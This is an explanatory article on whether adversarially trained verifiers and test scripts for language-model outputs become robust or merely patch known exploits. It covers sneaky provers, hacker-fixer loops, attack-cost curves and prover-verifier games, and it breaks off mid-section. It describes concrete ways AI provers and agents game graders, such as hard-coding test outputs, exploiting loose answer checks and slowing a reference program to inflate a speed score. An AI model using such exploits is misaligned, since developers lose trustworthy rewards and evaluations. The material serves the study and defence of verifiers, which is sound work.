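# Whether adversarially trained verifiers become robust or only patch known exploits

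## What does it mean for a trained verifier to be robust?

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether a proposed solution to a problem is correct. Developers of large language models use verifiers to grade benchmarks, pick the best of several answers, and provide the reward in reinforcement learning. There, a model writes many solutions, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers call the model that writes the solutions the prover.

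Verifiers make mistakes, and a prover in training tends to find them. One remedy is adversarial training, which means training a system on inputs that an attacker has chosen to make it fail. For a verifier, the attacker is a sneaky prover, a model rewarded for wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. The developer collects these solutions, trains the verifier to reject them, trains a new sneaky prover against the improved verifier, and repeats. After some rounds, the verifier may well reject the tricks it was trained on, but it may not reject tricks that nobody has tried. Calling a verifier "robust" is therefore of little use without specifying whether the claim covers untried tricks or only those it was trained on.

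### A learned verifier and a programmatic one

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model trained to read a grade-school maths problem and a candidate solution, then output the probability that the solution is correct. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets six of the 96 cookies. A good verifier gives a high score to a solution that ends at 6, and a low score to one that adds four and two, gets six dozen cookies and ends at 4.5. For training data, Cobbe and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each problem from another model and labelled each one by its final answer alone. A solution that reaches 6 through bad reasoning is labelled correct, so the training labels contain some errors.

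A programmatic verifier is not trained. Suppose a task asks for a function that sorts a list, and the verifier runs the function on ten lists and gives full reward if all ten outputs match. A function that stores the ten expected outputs and looks them up will pass without sorting anything. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) catalogues similar mistakes in graders, such as running only the tests the model can see or accepting printed text in place of a returned value. The same problem arises on a larger scale when the prover is an agent that works on a computer and test scripts inspect the files it leaves behind. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) call such a verifier hackable if an agent can reach the target reward without satisfying the task's instructions. They define an exploit as the mechanism that gets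 the agent past the verifier. For learned verifiers too, an exploit is a particular way of getting a wrong solution accepted.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier can err by accepting a wrong solution (a false positive) or by rejecting a correct one (a false negative). *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang et al., 2021) took its terms for the absence of these errors from interactive proofs in complexity theory, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a limited but trusted verifier. *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024) restated the definitions for language models. Here, $c(x,z)$ is 1 if $z$ is a correct solution to problem $x$ and 0 if it is wrong, and $v(x,z)$ is the verifier's score between 0 and 1.

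- Completeness: for every problem $x$, the helpful prover $h$ writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it, so $c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1$.
- Soundness: for every problem $x$ and every prover $s$ in an allowed set $S$, if $c(x,s(x))=0$ then $v(x,s(x))=0$.

A verifier that rejects everything is sound but useless, so a robust verifier must be complete as well as sound. Kirchner and colleagues let $S$ contain the provers of the same model family as the helpful one, because they reason that a verifier only has to withstand the kind of model whose answers people will ask it to check. They concede that neural networks will not meet either definition exactly, and in practice they settle for a low rate of false positives on wrong solutions that an attacker finds with limited optimisation. This is much weaker than the definition of soundness, by an amount that depends on the attacker.

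Some soundness failures have little to do with attacks. *Trust but Verify* (2026) points out that a language model used as a verifier can reject good arguments and pass bad ones when a problem is near the limit of its competence. Adversarial training may teach such a model to distrust certain patterns, but that probably can't replace knowledge of the subject.

### Why a prover finds the mistakes

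Random testing can easily miss rare errors. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) note in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. But a prover under optimisation increasingly samples from wherever the scores are high, rather than at random.

In group relative policy optimisation, a common form of reinforcement learning for language models, the prover writes a group of solutions to one problem. Training computes each solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the prover writes eight wrong solutions and the verifier accepts one by mistake. The average reward is 1/8, so the accepted solution gets an advantage of about +2.6 and the others about −0.4 each, just as if the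 accepted solution were correct. Training then makes similar solutions more likely. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), makes the general point that the method amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. Ray notes that the prover needs only repeated reward to learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes, not access to its code.

Gupta and Joshi distinguish a verifier's random errors, which a prover cannot learn to cause, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the solution, such as its format. A systematic false positive becomes exploitable when the prover produces the property that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that property. Training a sneaky prover, which earns reward only from wrong solutions, is a way to search for triggers that an ordinary prover may never produce.

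Hand-written verifiers are exposed to this as well. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) treats the phenomenon as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure loses its value once people optimise for it.

### One round of adversarial training

A round is one turn of training the attacker against the current verifier and the verifier against the attacks collected. Kirchner and colleagues use the following scheme in checkability training, which aims to make a strong model's solutions easy for a weaker one to check:

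1. Collect solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, with equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.
2. Train the verifier on this collection to tell the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.
3. Freeze the verifier and train the prover against it by reinforcement learning. In its helpful role the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly, and in its sneaky role for incorrect ones.
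4. Label the new solutions, add them to the collection and begin the next round.

Labelling requires a source of truth other than the verifier. In grade-school maths an answer key provides it.

When the verifier is a set of test scripts, a patch replaces step 2. Zeng and colleagues describe a loop in which one model (the hacker) searches for a way to earn the reward without doing the task, and another (the fixer) rewrites the scripts to block it. The loop keeps a patch only if known legitimate solutions still pass and a fresh attempt at the task succeeds. These checks protect completeness, since the easiest way to stop every exploit is to make the tests impossible to pass.

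### The objective in symbols

The goal behind these rounds has a standard mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The defender chooses the model's parameters to minimise the loss caused by the strongest allowed attack. Mądry and colleagues call the attacker's part the inner maximisation and the defender's part the outer minimisation.

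For a verifier with parameters $\theta$, let $\ell(v,c)$ be a loss that is zero when the score $v$ agrees with the truth $c$ and grows as they diverge. Let the provers in $S$ be sneaky ones that write only wrong solutions. With half the weight on the helpful prover and half on the sneaky one, as in the game of Kirchner and colleagues, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \left\{ \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v_\theta(x,h(x)),\,c(x,h(x)))\big] \;+\; \tfrac12\, \max_{s\in S}\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\ell(v_\theta(x,s(x)),\,0)\big] \right\}$$

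The verifier minimises the loss that the strongest allowed prover can cause, while still scoring honest solutions correctly. The first term stops the verifier from rejecting everything, and the second represents soundness. If $S$ contains every possible prover, then for each problem the strongest one picks the wrong solution that the verifier scores highest.

With the minimum on the outside, the verifier commits first and the prover responds. Anil and colleagues proved that the reverse order gives bad solutions, because a prover that commits first does best by telling the verifier nothing useful. Gilmer and colleagues make a related point about security. An attack procedure that ignores the defender's model produces a fixed distribution of inputs, which the defender can sample and train on. If attackers respond to the defender's model, there is no fixed distribution to learn.

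Actual training cannot compute the maximum. It replaces $S$ with the attackers found so far, $s_1,\dots,s_k$. Writing $L(\theta,s)$ for the expected loss that prover $s$ causes, the relation is

$$\max_{i\le k} L(\theta,s_i) \;\le\; \max_{s\in S} L(\theta,s)$$

because the collected attackers all belong to $S$. So the loss on known attacks is a lower bound on the worst case. Driving it to zero says nothing, by itself, about the right-hand side, and most of the disagreement over adversarial training concerns how far the right-hand side comes down along with the left.

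The set $S$ is the formal counterpart of a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may do, know and spend. Carlini and colleagues divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For a verifier the goal is acceptance of a wrong solution. Knowledge can range from bare scores to the full source code, and capabilities cover matters such as the length of a solution, the files an agent may touch and the number of attempts. An attacker without limits could simply overwrite the test script, and no amount of training would help against that. (Zeng and colleagues remove this option by running the verifier in a separate sandbox that receives only the agent's output files.)

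### Five blind spots and three outcomes

Take a small answer checker for the cookie problem. It looks for a line marked "final answer", reads the number there and compares it with 6. It has five blind spots:

- Stray number: if no line carries the mark, the checker reads the first number in the text. "It cannot be 6, so each person eats 4.5" passes.
- Many answers: if several lines carry the mark, one match is enough. A list of every number from 1 to 20 passes.
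- Loose tolerance: anything within 10% passes, so 6.5 does.
- Lost sign: the checker drops minus signs, so −6 passes.
- Lost unit: the checker ignores words after the number, so "6 dozen" passes.

An exploit class is the set of exploits that rely on the same blind spot. The list from 1 to 20 and the list from 3 to 9 are different exploits in one class. An attack family is the set of attacks that one search method produces, such as all the attacks that one reinforcement-learning run finds or one human tester writes. One family can include exploits from several classes and none from others. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) makes this distinction when it asks whether a defence blocks the underlying exploit classes or only one model's attack style.

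If a sneaky prover finds the stray number and the many answers, and the developer trains or patches the checker against them, there are three possible outcomes.

The developer may have only patched the verifier, closing the exploits already seen. Loose tolerance, the lost sign and the lost unit would then be as easy to find and exploit as before. A patch can also close only part of the blind spot it targets. For example, a rule against more than ten marked lines blocks a list of twenty but not a list of seven.

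Alternatively, new exploits may remain but take longer to find. If the developer also tightens the tolerance from 10% to 0.1%, 6.5 fails but 6.005 still passes. Far fewer wrong answers pass, so a search takes longer to find one. Kirchner and colleagues measure this kind of gain by counting the training steps a new sneaky prover needs to find an exploit. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar measure, the computing power needed to train a winning adversary.

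A verifier is worst-case robust if no allowed attack succeeds against it. Mądry and colleagues stress that a near-zero value of their objective would guarantee this for all allowed attacks, known or not. The toy checker can reach this standard because the list of its five blind spots is complete and someone can fix them all. Nobody has such a list for a model that scores free-form reasoning. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a negative goal because the defender has to show that no attack works, and failed attacks make that more believable without proving it.

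Whether a verifier counts as robust depends heavily on the threat model. If the prover may submit only one positive whole number after the mark, none of the five blind spots matters for the cookie problem, and the developer has reached worst-case robustness on it without training anything. But on a problem whose answer is 600, 590 would still pass. Limiting the number of attempts has a similar effect. If the easiest remaining exploit takes 10,000 attempts to find and the threat model allows 1,000, the exploit still exists but no allowed attacker can reach it. A claim of robustness is therefore hard to check unless it states the attempt limit. All three outcomes can look identical on the attacks already collected, so telling them apart requires attacks from outside the training set.

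### Go engines and image classifiers as evidence

Much of the relevant evidence comes from image classifiers and Go engines, not verifiers. Researchers have attacked and defended image classifiers for well over a decade, and the min-max objective took its present form in that work. In Go, Tseng and colleagues alternated, as verifier training does, between training an adversary to beat the engine and training the engine to beat the adversary. In all three cases, the question is whether a network that has learned to handle the attacks of past rounds also handles the next one. The systems differ in the following ways.

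| System | Who moves | What counts as an error | Is the true answer known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned verifier | The prover submits a finished solution and the verifier scores it | Accepting a wrong solution or rejecting a correct one | Where an answer key exists; otherwise often not |
| Programmatic verifier | The prover submits code or changes files, then the tests run | Reward for an undone task, or none for a legitimate solution | Only as far as the tests, or a separate judge, capture the task |
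| Go engine | Two players alternate legal moves | A blunder that loses the game | The rules settle who won, but the best move is usually unknown |
| Image classifier | The attacker slightly alters a given image and the classifier labels it | A wrong label | Yes, on the assumption that small changes leave the label true |

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) study an adversary that can only place stones or pass. They look for non-transitivity as the sign of an exploit: the adversary beats the engine, the engine beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. Without that pattern, the adversary might just be the better player. They also observe that optimal play is intractable in a game as complex as Go, so an engine must have weak spots. That argument does not transfer directly to a verifier. A Go engine has to move or pass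 on every turn, whereas a verifier only has to judge a solution and can reject whatever looks doubtful, at some loss of completeness.

Image classifiers are usually trained against a much narrower set of attacks than verifiers face. A typical threat model lets the attacker change each pixel only slightly, and researchers assume that a picture of a cat still shows a cat afterwards. Small changes to a maths solution cannot be assumed to preserve its correctness, because changing one digit can make a correct solution wrong. A sneaky prover also need not start from a correct solution at all. Verifier training therefore has to determine separately whether each new attack is a correct solution, and it has to handle a much larger and less regular set of attacks.

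## How can a test tell robustness from patched exploits?

The usual test is to freeze the hardened verifier and attack it again. The result is less informative if the new attacker closely resembles the ones in training. Suppose the developer has patched the cookie checker from the previous section against stray numbers and lists of more than ten answers. It still accepts 6.5, −6, "6 dozen" and a list of seven answers, and an attacker similar to those in training could miss these holes.

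### Seven tests, from weakest to strongest

The weakest test replays the old attacks. If one still works, training failed even on the attacks it covered, but if they all fail, the developer learns only that those particular exploits are closed. The patched cookie checker passes this test. KataGo, a strong open-source Go engine, also passed. Tseng and colleagues report that it never lost to the original adversary after training on positions from a known attack. Many published claims of robustness rest on replay or something close to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 defences meant to stop people from manipulating language models. Most had near-zero attack success in their original evaluations, but attackers that searched for weaknesses in the finished defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

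A harder test lets the old attacker continue training while the verifier stays frozen. The attacker starts from a known exploit and tries variations. Against the cookie checker, it would shorten its lists and soon reach seven. In the KataGo case, more training raised the adversary's win rate from 0% to 92%, using 8% of the computing power spent on the defence, and the winning strategy was only a slight variant of the old one. Such a result means the patch closed some exploits in a class and left the rest open. If the attacker fails, close variants are probably closed too, but an attacker trained entirely on one trick may be bad at switching to a different one.

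Developers can test for this by training a fresh attacker from another starting point, such as a new copy of the base model or a checkpoint from before the old attacker found its exploit. Tseng and colleagues started from an early checkpoint to test an engine that had been through nine rounds of adversarial training. The new adversary won 81% of games when the engine searched 512 positions per move, using a variant of the attack that the training had targeted. If a fresh attacker rediscovers an old class of exploit, the hardening has not closed that class, and if it finds a new class, the hardening has not generalised that far. If it fails, but the same attacker with the same budget beats the unhardened verifier, the developer has some evidence of robustness to untried attacks.

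New attackers that share a training method may also share its limits, so the next step is to change the reward or the search method. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can overfit to the attack used in training, even if that attack is the strongest known, and that running several nearly identical attacks adds little. Suppose a verifier outputs only "accept" or "reject". A sneaky prover trained by reinforcement learning gets no reward for coming close, so it may never start to learn, while a program that tries thousands of variants might still get through. If it does, the prover failed because of its search method, not because the verifier was robust. If several quite different methods all fail, weak search is a less likely explanation.

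Attacking a verifier with a stronger model tests whether its protection extends beyond the ability of the attacker used in training. Zeng and colleagues used a small model to harden the test scripts of Terminal Bench, a set of command-line tasks, and then had three larger models attack them without hints. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 7.8% of attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 8.2% and Claude Opus 5 in 12.1%. A stronger model may succeed because the exploit was too hard for the hardening model, or just because the two models try different things. If it fails, that is evidence that the verifier is robust against provers of roughly that strength.

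Giving the attacker the verifier's source code, or its weights if it is a neural network, changes the results much more. Against the same hardened Terminal Bench scripts, Opus 5 succeeded in 5.2% of attempts when it had a list of publicly known exploits, in 12.1% with no help, and in 63.1% when it could read the code. (Zeng and colleagues suggest that the list did badly because the known exploits no longer fit the changed environment.) The 63.1% does not predict how often a prover would succeed without seeing the code, but it does show that the scripts still have exploitable flaws. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works, since the design is unlikely to stay secret. An informed attacker's failure is therefore stronger evidence of robustness than a blind attacker's. The attacker also needs to use what it knows. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial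 Example Defenses* (2020) examined the papers behind thirteen defences for reasons each might fail, and then the code, before developing attacks.

Human experts come last because they can invent attacks that no search method was set up to look for. On a subset of the cases in Nasr and colleagues, human testers collectively succeeded on every case, while automated search succeeded on 69%. Human testing often yields what *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) calls an existence proof, an example that shows a failure is possible without measuring how common it is. One such example refutes a claim of worst-case robustness. If the experts find nothing, the value of that result depends on who they were and how long they tried.

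### Holding out a whole class of exploits

A developer who has only old attacks can still train a verifier on some and test it on the rest, but splitting them at random is a mistake. Reinforcement learning repeats whatever works, so one sneaky prover may produce thousands of answer lists that differ only in their numbers. A random split puts near-duplicates on both sides, so a verifier that has learned only to reject lists will seem to handle new attacks.

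The better design sorts the attacks into groups by exploit class or attack family. The developer then hardens a separate verifier for each group, always from the same starting point, leaving that group out of training and testing on it afterwards. For a learned verifier with four of the cookie checker's weaknesses, the results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Exploit class | Attack success before hardening | After training on all four classes | After training on the other three |
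|---|---|---|---|
| Stray number | 60% | 2% | 55% |
| Many answers | 70% | 3% | 64% |
| Loose tolerance | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| Lost sign | 40% | 2% | 9% |

The excellent results in the middle column cover only kinds of attack the verifier has seen. For the stray number, direct training reduces attack success by 58 percentage points and training on the other classes reduces it by five, so that class was patched. Most of the protection against the lost sign came from training on other exploits, perhaps because the verifier learned to compare the whole answer more carefully. Averaging the last column would give 43.5% and hide the difference between the two exploits.

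Holding out a family is easier than holding out a class, because the developer needs to know only which search method produced each attack. But two search methods can find the same weakness, so a held-out family may contain nothing new. Holding out a class avoids this, but somebody has to judge which exploits belong together. Either way, somebody has already found every held-out attack, so the method only approximates a test on unknown attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026), a study of detectors for network intrusions, calls it a controlled proxy, because it changes only whether the detector has seen the family and keeps the network environment the same. Estimating how many exploits nobody has found needs other methods.

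Information can also leak through routes other than the training examples:

- **Thresholds and prompts.** *Escalate or Close* (2026), which tests detectors of attacks on websites, keeps the held-out family out of training, recalibration and the choice of every threshold. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) also removes it from the examples that language-model detectors see in their prompts.
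- **Shared background.** The kernel-evidence study holds out harmless sessions from the same machines as the held-out attacks, since a detector might otherwise learn to recognise the machine. A verifier could likewise recognise a maths problem, so all solutions to one problem belong on the same side of the split.
- **Pretraining.** A language model may have read about the held-out exploit long before anyone hardened it. *Escalate or Close* notes that model providers do not fully document their training data, so its hold-out tests only what fitting to the known families does to a detector. The researchers also screened a model trained before Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, became public.

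A table of results by attack family does not prove that any family was held out of training. *NeuroTrace* (2026) trains one detector on a mixture of attacks in one experiment and reports its score on each, but explicitly states that this does not test unseen attacks. Even very high scores on families that were held out can be hard to interpret. In *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026), a detector of attempts to extract a model's hidden instructions caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from held-out families with no false alarms, but there were only four families. The detector may have learned something general, or the four families may resemble each other, and only a new attacker searching for attacks that evade the detector could settle which.

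### Attack-cost curves

An attack-cost curve plots the attack success rate against what the attacker spends, in attempts, training steps or computing time. In the simplest case an attacker guesses, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability $q$. The chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^n.$$

If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance ($q$) of fooling the verifier, the chance of at least one success is about 10% after 100 attempts, 63% after 1,000 and almost 100% after 10,000. Evaluations that allow different numbers of attempts can therefore give very different results for the same verifier. An attacker that learns can make the results even more misleading. Its success rate may stay at zero for a long time and then rise steeply, because the first accepted exploit gives training something to reinforce. An evaluation that stops before the rise would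 make the verifier look perfect.

A developer can train the same kind of fresh attacker against the verifier before and after hardening, then plot its exploit success against its training budget. Comparing the two curves helps distinguish the three outcomes of hardening. If hardening only patched known exploits, the curves will roughly coincide. If it made exploits harder to find, the second curve will rise later. If it made the verifier worst-case robust, the second curve will stay at zero, but that will also happen if the next exploit lies just beyond the budget.

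Tseng and colleagues measure a Go engine's robustness by the computing power needed to beat it. They point out that experiments can only put an upper bound on this quantity, because somebody may find an attack that needs less. Their results also depend on how much the engine searches. When the engine from the nine rounds searched 256 positions per move, the fresh adversary won over 60% of games after 500 GPU-days (days of computing on one V100 graphics processor). The original adversary had needed longer to exploit the unhardened engine, so at this search level the nine rounds seem to have achieved very little. At 4,096 positions per move, the rounds helped a lot, at least against this adversary. Its win rate levelled off at 4% after 1,401 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary had beaten the unhardened engine in 97% of games after 2,223 GPU-days.

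When a test uses a single attack budget, Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling it and checking whether the attack success rate rises. If it does, the first rate was an underestimate. They add that few realistic threat models would allow an attacker 100 steps of optimisation but not 1,000.

### Weak attackers and strict verifiers

A low attack success rate may reflect a weak attacker. In nine rounds of adversarial training in Go, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did badly against the engines they were trained to beat, so those engines looked robust. The ninth adversary then beat all of those engines. Tseng and colleagues concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

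Carlini and colleagues recommend running the same attack on two controls, a similar system without the defence and a system that someone has broken on purpose. For a verifier, the developer might plant an exploit, such as accepting any solution that contains the phrase "as required", and record how long the sneaky prover takes to find it. If the prover never finds it, its failure to find other exploits is weak evidence that there are none. An attacker with more access should also do at least as well as one with less. If it does worse, its attack was probably badly run.

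The verifier may also have become stricter about everything. Suppose a learned verifier accepts solutions that score above 0.5, and hardening lowers all its scores by 0.2. Attack success falls, but the developer could have achieved the same result without training by raising the threshold to 0.7. An evaluation therefore has to report how many correct solutions the verifier accepts. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, some intermediate versions of one hardened verifier rejected every attack and every correct solution. When Zeng and colleagues removed the checks that protect legitimate solutions, Opus 5's attack success rate with the source code fell from 63.1% to 57.5%. That looks like an improvement on its own, but its honest success rate also fell, from 91.2% to 71.2%.

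For a verifier with an adjustable threshold, Carlini and colleagues suggest plotting how often it accepts wrong solutions and how often it rejects correct ones at each setting. A simpler option is to set the old and new verifiers to accept the same share of correct solutions, say 95%, and then compare how often attacks succeed against each. The correct solutions need to be new. In one of Zeng and colleagues' cases, a patched verifier accepted all 11 stored solutions but rejected a legitimate new one.

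### What zero successes allow

The final KernelBench verifier in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, which scores programs for graphics processors, accepted none of 133 attacks based on published exploits and none of 49 attacks written without hints. Zero successes do not mean a success rate of zero. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

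$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

For 133 attempts this gives a bound of about 2.2%, and for 49 attempts about 5.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts is a good approximation. A 2.2% success rate would matter in training. If a prover wrote solutions in groups of eight at that rate, about one group in six would contain a wrong solution that the verifier accepted. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 attempts with no successes.

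The 2.2% bound is also too low, because the 133 attempts were not independent. They came from 15 exploit strategies, with about nine attempts each. If attempts at the same strategy tended to succeed or fail together, the evidence would be closer to 15 trials, for which the bound is 18%. The right bound lies between the two.

Both bounds apply only to the attacker that made the attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro. It wrote its submissions once, and the researchers scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier, so the model never got to react to the hardened one. Another task in the same benchmark shows how much the choice of attacker can matter. The verifier there divided the running time of a reference program by that of the submitted one, and attackers could get an enormous score by slowing down the reference. None of 49 attempts without the source code found this trick, but attackers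 with the source code found it twice.

### Per-trial and per-task rates

A per-trial rate is the share of all attack attempts that succeed. A per-task rate is the share of tasks on which at least one attempt succeeds, so more attempts can raise it but not lower it. After hardening, Opus 5 without hints succeeded in 12.1% of its attempts on Terminal Bench, and at least once on 17.6% of the 102 tasks, with three attempts per task. If every task had been equally vulnerable, three attempts at 12.1% would have broken about 32% of them. Instead, the 37 successful attempts fell on 18 tasks, an average of about two out of three attempts on each. Most of the verifier scripts resisted this attacker and a minority failed more often than not, which the per-trial rate alone would not show.

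A similar problem arises when an evaluation uses several attacks. Suppose one attack fools a verifier on problems 1 to 30 out of 100 and another on problems 31 to 60. Each attack succeeds on 30% of the problems, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on 60%. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the strongest attack on each example before averaging.

The relevant exploit rate depends on how the verifier is used. The per-trial rate is roughly right for a benchmark that gives each model one attempt per task. A prover in reinforcement learning may meet the same task many times, so the per-task rate over many attempts is more relevant, and three attempts are too few to estimate it well. Across the three benchmarks in Zeng and colleagues' study, Opus 5 could exploit 295 tasks without hints before hardening. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. For any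 one of those 201 tasks, three failures put an upper bound of 63% on the success rate per attempt.

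## Did verifiers become harder to fool in checkability training?

Checkability training began with toy problems simple enough that researchers knew exactly what a sound verifier would do. In Anil and colleagues' game, the verifier earns reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes. Both therefore gain from an honest proof when the true answer is yes, but when it is no, the prover can gain only by deceiving the verifier.

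In one problem, the prover sees whether a bit is 0 or 1 and sends the verifier one token to argue that it is 1. The prover can send token 0 only if the bit is 0 and token 1 only if the bit is 1, but it can send any other token in either case, so only token 1 proves its claim. The other problem, FindThePlus, uses 10-by-10 images that each contain one small plus sign, either red or blue. The prover always argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can process only part of the image, so it needs the prover to tell it where to look and can then check that spot for a blue plus.

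### The prover's tell

A verifier can do well in this game without checking anything. If the prover in training happens to send token 9 when the bit is 1 and token 7 when it is 0, the verifier can learn to accept token 9. Anil and colleagues call such a cue a "tell", a feature of the messages that correlates with the right answer but does not prove it. Written solutions can have tells too. If every wrong solution to the cookie problem in the training data opened with "Certainly", a verifier could learn to reject solutions with that word without counting the cookies. Its accuracy would be high until a prover stopped using the word.

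High accuracy during training therefore cannot rule out a tell. Anil and colleagues froze the trained verifier and tried to fool it in two ways. They continued training the prover against it, and they also used a numerical optimiser to adjust the message directly, making the verifier as likely as possible to say yes. For comparison, they trained a second verifier with a cooperative prover that always argued for the true answer.

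Both verifiers still said yes whenever yes was right and the prover argued well for it (a recall of 1.0). When the answer was no, the cooperatively trained verifier was wrong every time, on both problems and against both attacks. The adversarially trained one got every such case right on the bit problem, and on FindThePlus it scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. Anil and colleagues label these figures "precision", the share of yes verdicts that are right, but they must be specificity, the share of no cases that the verifier gets right. Half of the cases in each problem were yes cases, so a verifier that said yes to everything would have a precision of 0.5, not the 0 reported for the cooperatively trained one.

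The near-perfect scores are partly due to selection. On the bit problem, the researchers trained until the verifier scored 1.0. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they reported the checkpoint that did best against the optimised messages, from the best of four random starts. So adversarial training can produce a sound verifier when a simple one exists, but a developer who stopped at an arbitrary point might have ended up with a worse one. Anil and colleagues also acknowledge that their attacks may have missed false proofs the verifier would accept.

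### The same game with language models

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to grade-school maths, with provers and verifiers from the GPT-4 family. They added 100,000 synthetic problems to the original set, then trained the prover on one half of the combined set and the verifier on the other, so that the two never trained on the same problem.

In every round, the verifier starts from the same initial weights, trains for the same amount of time and trains on the same number of solutions per problem. In round 0, these solutions all come from the base prover. In later rounds, solutions from each earlier round's prover replace some of them, in equal shares. A round-4 verifier differs from a round-0 verifier only in the solutions it was trained on. The prover also restarts each round, so each sneaky prover is a new attacker, though always trained from the same starting point.

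The verifier learns from pairs. For a correct solution $z^+$ and an incorrect solution $z^-$ to the same problem $x$, it minimises

$$-\log\sigma\big(V(x,z^+)-V(x,z^-)\big),$$

where $V$ is its score, now any real number, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns the difference into a probability. A small penalty on $V^2$ keeps the scores centred near zero. This loss teaches the verifier to rank solutions to the same problem, and gives it no natural threshold for accepting one. That is partly why the results below come as training steps, not as the share of wrong solutions accepted.

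A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, with a prompt that assigns the role. The sneaky prompt asks for a subtle flaw that changes the answer. Let $q=1$ if a solution suits its role (correct for the helpful prover, incorrect for the sneaky one) and $q=0$ if it does not. Let $V'$ be the solution's score minus the average score in its batch, which contains solutions to one problem in one role. Kirchner and colleagues tried three rewards:

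$$R_{\text{signed}}=\begin{cases}(2q-1)\,V' & \text{if } V'>0\\ -1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{gated}}=\begin{cases}V & \text{if } q=1\\ -2 & \text{if } q=0\end{cases}\qquad R_{\text{score}}=V$$

Their full names for the first two are "signed relative convincingness" and "correctness-gated convincingness". They call training with the third "iterative goodharting" because it rewards the prover only for the verifier's score, as ordinary reinforcement learning against a learned reward does.

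Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions that score 3, 1.5, 0.5 and −1, and only the second is correct. The average is 1, so the values of $V'$ are 2, 0.5, −0.5 and −2. The signed reward gives 2, −0.5, −1 and −1. The correct solution gets a higher reward than the two wrong solutions that scored below average, even though the sneaky prover is meant to write wrong ones. The gated reward gives 3, −2, 0.5 and −1, so the correct solution ranks lowest. The signed reward keeps the sneaky prover close to convincing solutions while it learns to make them wrong, whereas the gated reward pushes it towards wrong answers at once. The signed reward gave the best results, and the main experiments use it.

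### The theorem behind the training

Kirchner and colleagues justify the game with a theorem about a verifier-leading Stackelberg equilibrium. The verifier picks its scoring rule first, knowing that the prover will then choose the strategy that does best against that rule. The players are in equilibrium when neither can gain by changing strategy. According to the theorem, such an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. Anil and colleagues had proved a similar result for their yes-or-no game.

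In equilibrium the verifier is sound, meaning that no wrong solution gets a positive score. The verifier makes no errors on what the two provers actually write. If some other wrong solution to a single problem would get a positive score, the sneaky prover could earn more by switching to it on that problem and leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The sneaky prover would then not have been playing its best response, as equilibrium requires.

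This argument needs a prover that can produce any solution to any problem and change one output without affecting the others, so the theorem lets the prover be any function from problems to solutions. A language model can represent only a small part of that set, it samples its outputs at random, and reinforcement learning may never reach the outputs that would exploit the verifier. The proof also assumes that some verifier is always right, which a network a thousand times smaller than the prover may be unable to achieve. Even if a suitable equilibrium exists, training is not guaranteed to find it, and Kirchner and colleagues say that alternating between the two players can at best find an approximate, local equilibrium. Their preferred reward also breaks the theorem's condition that a solution that suits the prover's role always earns more than one that does not, as the example above illustrates.

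The limited prover is the most important of these gaps for untried attacks. The theorem guarantees soundness on every wrong solution because its prover searches all of them. If the prover finds only some exploits, the same reasoning protects the verifier against only those.

### Attacks on the finished verifiers

In the main training run, the sneaky prover needed more steps in each successive round before it wrote convincing wrong solutions. The verifier may have improved, but the helpful and sneaky provers share weights, so training one role may also have interfered with the other. Kirchner and colleagues therefore trained provers that were only ever sneaky, one with each of the three rewards, against frozen verifiers of several sizes from five rounds.

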